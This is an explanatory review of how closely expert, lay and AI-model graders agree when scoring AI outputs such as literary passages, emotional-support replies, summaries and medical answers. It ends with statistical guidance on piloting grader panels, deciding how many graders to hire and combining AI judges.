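Experts who grade AI outputs usually agree with one another more than lay people do, but how much more depends heavily on the quality they are judging. Three studies measured agreement within both groups. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had readers choose between literary passages by human writers and by AI models. *What Users Cannot See* compares two clinically trained raters of AI emotional support with 94 members of the public. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, reanalysed the scores that experts and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) gave to machine-written summaries of articles.

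| What the graders judged | Experts | Lay graders |
|---|---|---|
| Literary passages, style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Literary passages, quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Emotional support, soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Emotional support, reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Emotional support, endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Summaries, factual consistency | 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Summaries, fluency | 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Summaries, relevance | 0.40 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

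The figures are kappas for the literary passages and alphas for the summaries. For emotional support, they are weighted kappas for the experts and ICCs for the lay graders. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the studies used different items.

### Literary passages

The experts in the literary study were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. The lay graders were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Each comparison paired a passage by an MFA writer with one by an AI model, both up to 450 words long and imitating the same prize-winning author. Graders chose which passage was closer to the author's style and which was better written, without knowing who had written either.

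Chakrabarty and colleagues first tested AI models that worked only from instructions and examples. Their odds ratios imply that experts preferred the AI passage for quality about 27% of the time and lay readers about 57%, so the two groups had different tastes. Random clicking alone cannot explain the lay readers' low agreement, because it would have produced no preference for either kind of passage.

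The experts' dislike of AI prose accounts for some of their agreement. Suppose each expert rejected the AI passage in 73% of comparisons but chose those comparisons at random. Two experts would still agree 61% of the time, a kappa of about 0.22 if chance agreement is 50%. The observed kappa for quality was 0.41.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. A detection tool that had identified 97% of the earlier AI passages flagged only 3% of the new ones, and experts preferred the AI passage for quality 58% of the time. A preference that weak adds almost nothing to agreement, yet the experts' kappa for quality rose to 0.67, so they must have agreed about the merits of particular passages and not just about AI writing in general. Their kappa for style fell from 0.58 to 0.54. The lay readers' kappas were 0.12 for quality and 0.26 for style.

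Averaging lay judgments reduces their noise but does not remove a difference in taste between lay readers and experts. By the standard conversion, the average of eight lay readers' judgments would have been about as reliable as one expert's judgment in the first quality comparison, but it would have reliably favoured passages that the experts rejected.

Similar training may also partly explain the experts' agreement, as it may for the poets from one workshop. The MFA writers who judged the passages had also written the human ones, although none judged their own.

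### Emotional support

*What Users Cannot See* distinguishes three things an AI reply can do for someone in distress: soothe them, reframe their situation, and endorse their view of it. The experts' lead in agreement is clearest for soothing, where the 95% confidence intervals are 0.58 to 0.90 for experts and 0.15 to 0.44 for lay graders. For reframing, the intervals nearly touch, at 0.39 to 0.85 and 0.12 to 0.38. For endorsement, the experts' wide interval overlaps the lay interval of −0.01 to 0.19, so the apparent gap could be due to chance.

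Unlike the literary readers, these lay graders seem to have shared much of the experts' standard but applied it inconsistently. About three of them rated each reply, and the agreement between their average and the experts' average was 0.53 for soothing, 0.51 for reframing and 0.41 for endorsement. Correcting for the noise in both averages raises the first two figures to nearly 0.8. The corrected figure for endorsement is above 1, which is impossible and shows how imprecise estimates from such small samples are.

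The lay graders tended to overlook endorsement. A majority of them noticed it in only 18 of the 30 instances where both experts marked a form of it as present. The lay graders seldom reported endorsement that both experts considered absent. A company that relied on their votes would therefore underestimate how often its chatbot sided with the user, even if the votes ranked the replies reasonably well.

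The groups differed in more than expertise. Each lay grader saw one post and three replies and used a rubric adapted for lay people. The two experts each coded 60 replies, so they had much more practice. They also came from the same university's counselling programme, and one pair of colleagues can't show how closely counsellors in general would agree.

### Summaries and translations

Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The experts agreed closely about factual consistency, which a grader can check against the article. They agreed less than the crowdworkers about relevance (whether the summary covered the main points), and careful readers can easily disagree about which points are the main ones.

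The crowdworkers' agreement was almost the same for every quality they scored, which is odd for qualities as different as grammar and factual accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier suspect the crowdworkers had a limited understanding of the task. The workers may have formed one overall impression of each summary and based all its scores on that.

The crowdworkers applied a different standard from the experts. Agreement between the two groups was highest for relevance, at only 0.25. If both groups had applied the same standard, each with its own amount of noise, it would have been about √(0.40 × 0.50) = 0.45. The crowdworkers' higher agreement with one another is therefore weak evidence that they were better judges of relevance.

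In the first round of scoring, the experts agreed with one another less overall than the crowdworkers did, with a kappa coefficient of 0.41 compared with 0.49. The experts' kappa rose to 0.71 when they scored the summaries a second time. They had not become more knowledgeable in the meantime, so a second round might have raised the crowdworkers' agreement too.

Expert and lay graders also applied different standards to machine translation. In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators evaluate systems that crowdworkers had already ranked in an annual competition. The professionals ranked the systems very differently and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. But they marked individual errors instead of giving each sentence an overall score, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. The change in ranking also does not show which group's members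 agreed more with one another.

### Written criteria and overall verdicts

Many benchmarks use only expert graders, so they can't show whether expertise increases agreement, but they do show how much agreement varies among specialists. Agreement seems to depend heavily on how precise the criteria are. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, graders check facts such as whether a calculated value falls within a stated tolerance. Human raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. People without professional training could probably do nearly as well, as non-graduates did when marking simple biology questions.

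*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) also used yes-or-no criteria, for open-ended questions about law and finance. Professionals wrote the criteria and tried to make them objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer met them, but two experts who graded answers to 101 tasks reached a kappa of only 0.59. Some criteria concern how well an answer applies the law to the facts, and competent lawyers often disagree about that. The professionals agreed more readily on the criteria themselves, with independent experts endorsing 93.9% of them.

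Accepting a rubric is a much weaker form of agreement than giving the same grades. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics and scored answers independently. Only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. Yet the graders found all the automatically generated rubrics they reviewed at least mainly acceptable.

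In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared whole pieces of work by AI models with those of a human expert in the same field, without a list of criteria. Graders took more than an hour per comparison on average and agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer out of two, and errors were independent, each grader would have been right about 82% of the time. This estimate is rough because graders could also declare a tie and often considered subjective qualities such as style.

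Agreement was lower in *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), in which 50 people compared AI-written research reports. All had a graduate degree and either verified expertise in computer science or a specialisation in AI. Five people judged each of ten pairs of reports, and two people judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time on average. Under the same assumptions, that corresponds to 70% accuracy for each grader and about 84% for a majority vote of five.

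But with only ten pairs of reports, the evidence that these experts shared any standard is weak. If all 50 had chosen by coin toss, average agreement would have reached 58% or more about 9% of the time. Each expert judged only one pair, so the experiment also cannot show whether some were consistently better judges than others.

### Doctors and counsellors

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, includes physicians' verdicts on whether AI answers meet particular criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Each case was one criterion applied to one answer, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Since 77% of verdicts were positive, two physicians giving verdicts at random in that proportion would disagree on 35% of cases. If 22.5% of pairs disagreed, kappa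 would be about 0.36.

Some physicians were stricter overall than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as a mix of disagreement that varies from case to case and physicians' own inconsistency.

That interpretation overstates the disagreement, because their model has no separate term for whether an answer actually meets a criterion. A kappa of 0.36 implies that two physicians judging the same case share about 36% of the variance. The criteria account for 15.8 percentage points of this, which leaves about 20 for real differences between answers. Disagreement and inconsistency would still make up about 60% of the variance.

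Missing information was one cause of disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased as when there was no uncertainty. Uncertainty in medical knowledge itself had no detectable effect. Physicians presumably fill in missing patient details differently, but can agree that the evidence on a treatment is inconclusive and that the answer should say so.

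Borgohain and Mariathas also tested indirectly whether specialist knowledge affects agreement. Physicians who judged cases in their own specialty were no more or less likely to disagree with colleagues. However, each physician's specialty had to be inferred from the cases they had graded, and such a crude measure could easily hide a real effect.

Agreement also varies between medical tasks. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians agreed with one another 77% of the time on one set of cases and 88% on a set from an emergency department. Raw percentages this high can occur even when kappa is near zero. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians rating an AI model's labels for health questions gave identical scores 83% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.00 to 0.18.

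Psychiatrists agreed poorly even after practising together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages, after spending 90 minutes discussing the rubric and comparing practice ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.27 for all ratings together and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they rated.

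The psychiatrists tended to disagree most where mistakes could be most dangerous. Their ratings lay 0.60 points from their average on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on answers about attention-deficit disorder. The difference is modest on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most contentious categories, but the figure for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations was just as high.

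In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether a reply would encourage someone to seek help, and the third emphasised the user's cultural context. They disagreed most clearly about boundaries, meaning how well an answer conveyed the AI's limitations. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only if the AI explicitly reminded users that it was not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. The first accepted an answer that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

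This is good evidence that the psychiatrists had different standards for boundaries, but some of the statistics are weaker evidence than they appear. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 for boundaries, the third gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But the third gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so the 96% figure mostly shows that the third hardly distinguished between answers. A clearer definition might have settled much of the dispute, as it did for the retina specialists, if the psychiatrists had been willing to apply a rule they had not chosen.

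The claim that the third psychiatrist was stricter on every measure is also uncertain. Jafari and colleagues describe a scale on which 5 is best, but they interpret that psychiatrist's high scores on the two harm measures as greater concern about harm. If 5 was best on those measures too, that psychiatrist was the most lenient about harm.

Counselling experts agreed about as poorly. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 of them rated 18 Japanese-language sessions in which one AI model counselled another. Most had at least ten years of counselling experience, but the group had no calibration session. The ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five scales.

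Agreement on the fifth scale was only 0.03. That scale measured how well the counsellor responded to a client's reasons for not changing, but the simulated clients offered so little resistance that there was hardly anything to judge. More experienced graders could not have solved this problem, but clients who argued back would have given the experts responses they could tell apart.

### AI graders that contradict themselves

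Researchers can easily have an AI model grade the same item several times. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models three times each with identical prompts and settings, and calculated alpha between the runs:

| Task | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the summary consistent with the article? | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Which of two chatbots did better, or was it a tie? | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

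Even Qwen 3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict on the chatbots in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Different people who judged the same benchmark had an alpha of 0.48, so the model's three runs agreed with each other only slightly more than the people did. Anyone who ran the model only once could mistake a chance preference for a stable judgment.

Newer models can be much more consistent, though not on every task. Kiuchi and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 score each counselling session three times. The ICCs between runs were 0.84 to 0.96 for empathy, partnership and encouraging the client to talk about change. They were lower for overall quality (0.51 to 0.82) and for responding to resistance (0.33 to 0.66), the scale on which the human experts had almost no agreement. The low agreement on that scale therefore comes partly from the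 sessions or the scale itself, not only from the graders.

Much of a model's inconsistency comes from sampling, the partly random choice of each word it generates. Switching sampling off makes the model repeat its verdict, but this is no better evidence of sound judgment than a human grader repeating a remembered score. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that switching it off reduced accuracy against human labels on the summaries by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. These losses are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so they do not establish that switching sampling off does harm.

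Combining several runs was more useful. A majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a typical single run. But voting can remove only errors that vary from run to run. In the counselling study, all four models rated overall quality more than a point higher than the experts did, and averaging more runs would not have removed that difference.

### Expertise and working conditions

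The comparisons with lay graders suggest that training helps people agree about qualities it teaches them to recognise, such as an author's style or a reply's soothing technique. Its effect on broader judgements, such as which points in an article matter, is less certain. The table's eight rows come from only three studies, so they aren't eight independent tests.

How researchers select experts may affect agreement as much as whether they use experts at all. The two raters from one counselling programme agreed at 0.80 on soothing, while the three psychiatrists reached 0.20 on empathy and validation, a closely related quality. Jafari and colleagues had chosen the psychiatrists to represent different specialties and theoretical orientations. The two studies also used different answers and rubrics, so selection may explain only part of the gap.

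Studies also call very different people "experts". *RAVEL* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between writing experts who scored AI texts. All 36 had at least a bachelor's degree or were studying for a higher one, and seven came from engineering fields. Some might have counted as lay readers in the MFA study. Their high agreement could be due to clearer instructions or greater differences between the texts as easily as to skill in judging prose.

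Pay and attention are harder to separate from expertise. The professionals who worked on GDPval's tasks were well paid and had to pass an interview, training and a quiz, while lay graders often come from online platforms and spend a few minutes on a task. But the outside experts in the counselling study received only 500 yen, a few US dollars, for evaluating three complete sessions. Hasty reading may have lowered their agreement, as it can among crowdworkers.

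*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some evidence that careful non-experts can match specialists, though it studied text labelling rather than the grading of AI outputs, and the non-experts were the paper's own three authors. Subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that AI models labelled alike, but 60% of the time on texts that divided the models. The authors agreed about as well as the experts on the first set, and their agreement fell by a similar amount on the second. The clarity of the text affected agreement much more than which of these two groups labelled it.

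The authors knew the project well and had good reason to grade carefully, so they are not typical lay graders. A fairer test would recruit lay people, pay them as well as experts, and give them the same instructions, practice and time. If they then matched the experts on summaries but not on literary style, the earlier gap on summaries would more likely be due to working conditions, and the gap on style to literary training.

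## Choosing graders for AI outputs

A company that needs graders can run a small version of such a test. It can have experts and cheaper graders, such as lay people, novices or AI models, score the same AI outputs under the same conditions, then use the pattern of scores to decide which graders to use.

### Running a pilot

Suppose a company wants grades for a chatbot's answers to legal questions. It could have five lawyers and ten lay graders independently score the same 60 answers, after the same practice and with the same rubric. The answers should range from clearly bad to clearly good, because a batch of similar answers would make both groups look unreliable. About 15 answers should appear twice, spaced well apart, to measure each grader's consistency, and about 30 should have reference answers to measure accuracy.

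Reputation is a poor substitute for reference answers. Burgman and colleagues ran six workshops and compared specialists' standing among their peers with their accuracy before any discussion. The correlations ranged from 0.39 in the expected direction to 0.22 in the opposite one, and none was significant. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected, and the six correlations average nearly 0.2 in the expected direction. But a correlation of 0.2 would account for only 4% of the variation in accuracy. The specialists still had firm ideas about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves correlated 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them, although in some workshops the peers knew little about them beyond a one-minute introduction.

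Reference answers can come from later events, such as a court's ruling on the question, or from errors planted in otherwise good answers. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) used diagrams of how each patient's symptoms affect one another as the reference answers. AI models wrote descriptions of fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder from these diagrams. Two clinical raters and two other graders, both AI models, then looked for the causal links in the descriptions without seeing the diagrams. Their verdicts correlated only 0.32 to 0.41 with the diagrams, and the AI graders did about as well as the clinical raters. The graders may have missed some links because the descriptions omitted them, so a pilot that plants features should include a check that they appear in the text.

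Some outputs don't need a panel to establish correctness. If an AI model writes a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, a program checks every step. People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and whether the proof is useful or elegant.

A pilot of this size compares groups better than it compares individuals. A grader who is right 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95% on 30 items, so the top scorer will probably have been partly lucky. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick give the example of Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists at forecasting the American economy in the second half of 2005. His forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation.

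Mannes and colleagues recommend averaging the three to six judges with the best records. They tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The small group's average almost always beat the single judge with the best record, and often beat the whole crowd's average.

### How many graders to hire

In 1978 Robin Hogarth published a formula for the accuracy of a panel's average score. As Broomell and Budescu present it,

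validity of the average = v × √(J / (1 + (J − 1)r))

where J is the number of graders, v is each grader's validity (the correlation of that grader's scores with true quality), and r is the correlation between two graders.

The formula follows from adding up the scores. If true quality and every grader's scores have a variance of 1, the sum of J graders' scores has a covariance of Jv with true quality. The variance of the sum is J + J(J − 1)r, because each grader contributes 1 and each pair contributes 2r. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the formula. Averaging the scores instead of adding them gives the same correlation.

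Suppose that experts have a validity of 0.6 and correlate 0.5 with one another, while lay graders have a validity of only 0.3:

| Graders | 3 graders | 10 | 30 | 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (v = 0.6, r = 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Lay graders (v = 0.3, r = 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Lay graders with shared errors (v = 0.3, r = 0.3) | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

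The experts' average improves little after the first few, because experts share errors that averaging cannot remove. The average of lay graders, whose errors correlate at only 0.1, keeps improving as more are added. Fourteen lay graders are as accurate as three experts, and 36 are as accurate as any number of experts. A company would therefore save money with lay graders if an expert costs more than about five times as much as a lay grader.

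The saving disappears if the lay graders tend to make the same errors. When the correlation between their errors, r, rises to 0.3, even an unlimited number of them cannot match one expert. Someone who chose graders by agreement alone would prefer this group to one whose errors correlate at 0.1.

The pilot can distinguish the two kinds of lay grader because it measures both v and r. If graders' errors were independent, r would equal v², which is 0.09 for a validity of 0.3. A correlation of 0.1 between lay graders is close to that, but a correlation of 0.3 is far above it and must come mostly from shared error. The experts also share some error, since their correlation of 0.5 exceeds the 0.36 that independent errors would give.

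Broomell and Budescu report that Hogarth's main predictions held in a 1986 study by Ashton, even where some of the assumptions failed. But validity here is a correlation, so a panel with high validity may still grade too severely or too leniently to decide which answers pass.

### Four patterns

If the experts agree more than the cheaper graders and are also more accurate, the company should hire three to five experts, or enough lay graders to match their accuracy if that costs less. In the table, increasing the number of experts from three to five raises validity only from 0.73 to 0.77. The graders' average score is an estimate of quality with a known margin of error. At a validity of 0.73, it leaves 46% of the variation in quality unexplained, so a small gap between two answers' scores means little. Results may also differ by criterion. Trained non-teachers marked simple exam questions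 almost perfectly, so lay graders may be able to check whether an answer gives the right deadline while lawyers judge its reasoning.

Often experts agree with each other more than less expert graders do, but there are no reference answers to show whether they are also more accurate. Three to five experts are enough in this case. If their scores correlate at 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75 and the average of five has 0.83. Adding more experts would only measure their shared opinion more precisely. The company should recruit them from unconnected firms or schools, so that they are less likely to have learned the same mistakes. Their average score measures how much the profession approves of an answer, which may be all the company needs if its customers belong to that profession. If it needs to know whether the advice works, it would do better to spend the money for a sixth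 expert on finding out what happened to people who followed it.

The experts may instead be consistent but split into camps. Each expert would do well on the CWS index, and correlations would be high within a camp and low between camps. Adding graders will not settle such a dispute, so the company has to decide which standard it wants. If it wants concise answers, it should hire two or three experts who value concision, which is enough because each is consistent. If it wants both standards represented, it should hire two or three experts from each camp and report each camp's scores separately. An answer that one camp gives 9 and the other gives 3 has the same average as an answer that both give 6, but the two answers need different improvements. Averaging scores across camps makes sense only if the company believes each camp captures part of the same quality.

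Finally, the experts may contradict themselves. An expert whose repeated scores correlate 0.3 can have a validity of at most 0.55, however much that expert knows. The company should first look for a cause in the task, such as a vague question, too little time or answers that hardly differ, and then repeat the pilot. If the experts remain inconsistent and are no more accurate than lay graders, it should hire many graders from the cheaper group. The average of ten graders whose scores correlate 0.3 with one another has a reliability of 0.81.

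A single score from an inconsistent grader is very weak evidence of an answer's quality. Averaging such scores over several hundred answers can still show which of two chatbots is better, because random errors cancel out across answers as well as across graders. A preference for long answers that graders share would not cancel out, and could give the worse chatbot the higher average.

### Dropping graders who disagree

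Dropping graders who often disagree with their colleagues can work when most graders are usually right and make independent errors, but some of the panels that Cooke analysed did not meet those conditions.

Dropping dissenters can also harm a panel whose members are all equally good. Suppose that ten graders each have a validity of 0.5 and their scores correlate 0.35 with one another on average. By Hogarth's formula, the average of their scores has a validity of 0.78. If the company keeps only the five who agree most, and their scores correlate 0.6 on average, the validity falls to 0.61 because the company has dropped the graders whose errors would have cancelled those of the rest.

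The loss is worse when the dissenter is right, as when only one doctor recognises a rare disease. The company should ask dissenters for their reasons before dropping them. If a lawyer objects that an answer relies on an overturned case, the company can easily check the objection and, if it is correct, use it as a reference answer in the next pilot. Poor accuracy on reference answers and low consistency on repeated items are good reasons to drop a grader, but disagreement alone is not.

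### Criteria and discussion

Discussion can improve graders' accuracy as well as their agreement. In the workshops by Burgman and colleagues, specialists made private estimates, saw everyone's answers, discussed what the questions meant and what evidence they had, and then privately answered again. Average accuracy, measured against known true values, improved substantially in all six workshops. The group's average estimate after discussion was usually at least as accurate as the estimate of its most highly regarded member, but this comparison favours the group because the member's estimates came from before the discussion.

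The same convergence would be hard to interpret without true values to check the scores against. In the study by Oren and colleagues, two clinicians first scored six practice descriptions and discussed with the authors where they disagreed, until they had settled on a standard. They then separately scored another 330. Their agreement was at least 0.90 on seven general qualities, such as clarity and relevance. This is good evidence that two people can apply an agreed standard consistently, but two other clinicians might have settled on a different one.

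Written criteria can also hide disagreement by replacing a difficult question with an easy one. If graders check whether a legal answer cites at least three cases, almost all of them will agree. They may still disagree about whether the cases support the argument, which matters more to the client. A company that tightens its criteria should therefore check that scores still track the reference answers.

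The company should also keep the scores graders gave privately before any discussion and calculate agreement from those. It can use the scores given after discussion as final grades if they are more accurate on the reference items. If discussion has raised agreement but not accuracy, one persuasive grader may have spread a mistake.

### Panels of AI graders

AI models can go through the same pilot as people, including the repeated items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model that graded the same item again gave the same verdict 86% of the time, while different models agreed 76% of the time. A company that graded each item once with a single model would see neither kind of variation.

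Close agreement between AI graders is no guarantee that they agree with people. Oren and colleagues had three models score the same 330 patient descriptions as the two clinicians. For the third of the descriptions that models had written from demographic details alone, agreement on the seven general qualities was:

| Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two clinicians | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| Three AI models | 0.85 to 1.00 |
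| All five together | 0.66 to 0.78 |

The models agreed closely with each other, and so did the clinicians, so the drop in agreement must come from differences between the two groups. Agreement between a typical model and a typical clinician was probably about 0.5 to 0.7. The models may have been wrong, but qualities such as clarity have no reference answer, and the clinicians had agreed on their standard with the study's researchers.

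The models' near-perfect agreement is also less impressive than it looks. The study's coefficient, Gwet's AC2, can stay high when graders give nearly every item the same score, whereas kappa would fall. The models agreed much less, at 0.25 to 0.92, on whether the descriptions contained five elements of a psychological theory of the disorder.

Law provides a similar example. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three AI models and three trained law students grade GPT-5.4's reasoning about freedom-of-expression cases. The models graded consistently, but their scores aligned only weakly with the students'.

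Studies with reference answers can measure how much AI graders' errors overlap. Researchers use the fraction under the square root in Hogarth's formula, with r as the correlation between graders' errors, to estimate how many independent graders a panel is equivalent to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. The models' errors correlated 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

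Kohli also found that the best single model matched or beat the panel's majority vote. He chose the best model using the same items on which he compared it with the panel, which somewhat favours the single model. On one set of items, though, it led by 6.5 percentage points, which luck alone is unlikely to explain.

More capable models do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 400 pairs with known preferences. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with the 98% it would have reached if their errors had been independent.

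Mistakes in the reference answers could account for part of that correlation. Suppose three models are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors, but 4% of the reference answers are wrong. The models will then appear to be right about 91% of the time, and their apparent errors will correlate 0.40, because all three will usually be marked wrong on the items with wrong references. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the references hardly affected the correlation in a panel of ten weaker models. That result is less reassuring for very accurate models, because wrong references could cause many of their few apparent errors. A company should recheck any reference answer that all its best graders reject.

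Adding different models helps only if they are good enough. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones. The panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the vote of the three leading models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure accuracy and shared errors before choosing how to combine the votes. The pilot items with reference answers can serve this purpose.

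### Matching the experts' average

A model's scores can be closer to the experts' average than one expert's scores are to another's, even if the model is no better a grader than the experts. Averaging removes much of each expert's personal error, so the average is easier to match than any single expert's scores.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five AI models and three people score answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On how well the answers met verifiable requirements, two people's scores correlated at 0.47, while a model's and a person's correlated at 0.42. When the researchers instead compared the models with the average of all three people, the correlation rose to 0.52, so the models seemed to surpass the people.

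A fair comparison leaves one person out and compares both that person and the model with the average of the others. Measured this way, the correlation was about 0.49 for the models and about 0.55 for the left-out person. The gap was wider on whether the language was acceptable, a more subjective quality, with correlations of about 0.25 for the models and 0.43 for the person. Yet the models agreed with one another on that quality as closely as the people did.

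A model can also agree with a group's average score more closely than a typical member of the group does. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the AI grader's scores correlated 0.715 with the average of the sixteen managers, who correlated only 0.158 with one another. Hogarth's formula suggests that one manager would correlate about 0.34 with the average of the other fifteen. But the model's scores averaged 3.53 out of 5, while the managers' averaged 4.58, so it could have replaced them for ranking answers but not for deciding which answers deserve at least a 4. The comparison covered only ten scenarios.

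Even a fair comparison measures closeness to the experts' shared opinion, which may include shared errors. Suppose that each expert's score is the sum of an answer's true quality, an undeserved bonus for polished prose that all experts give, and a personal error. Let the first two have a variance of 1, let personal error have a variance of 2, and let all three be independent. A model that scores nothing but polish would then do as follows:

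| | One expert | Model that scores only polish |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another expert | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with the average of many other experts | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with true quality | 0.50 | 0 |

No comparison with the experts would expose this model. Reference answers would, and so would a few polished answers with serious mistakes.

The most encouraging results come from tasks with clear criteria. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that AI graders of scientific work matched the combined labels of five experts with kappas of 0.77 to 0.84. Combined labels are easy to match, but the paper also compares the AI graders with each expert separately. Those kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, similar to the 0.62 to 0.91 between pairs of experts.

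Even a poor grader can seem to match experts on items where the experts disagree. If two experts give opposite answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, a coin toss will agree with each of them about half the time, although they never agree with each other. *Beyond correlation* (2024) therefore recommends reporting results separately by how certain the human labels are. A model that does as well as people overall may do much worse than them on items they find clear.

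The choice of coefficient matters here too. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI graders, of which 36 correlated at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 also had kappas with people similar to those between people. A company that wants to rank chatbots could use any of the 36, but one that wants to know how many answers are acceptable should choose among the 27. It should also have experts regularly regrade a sample in case the chatbot's answers change.
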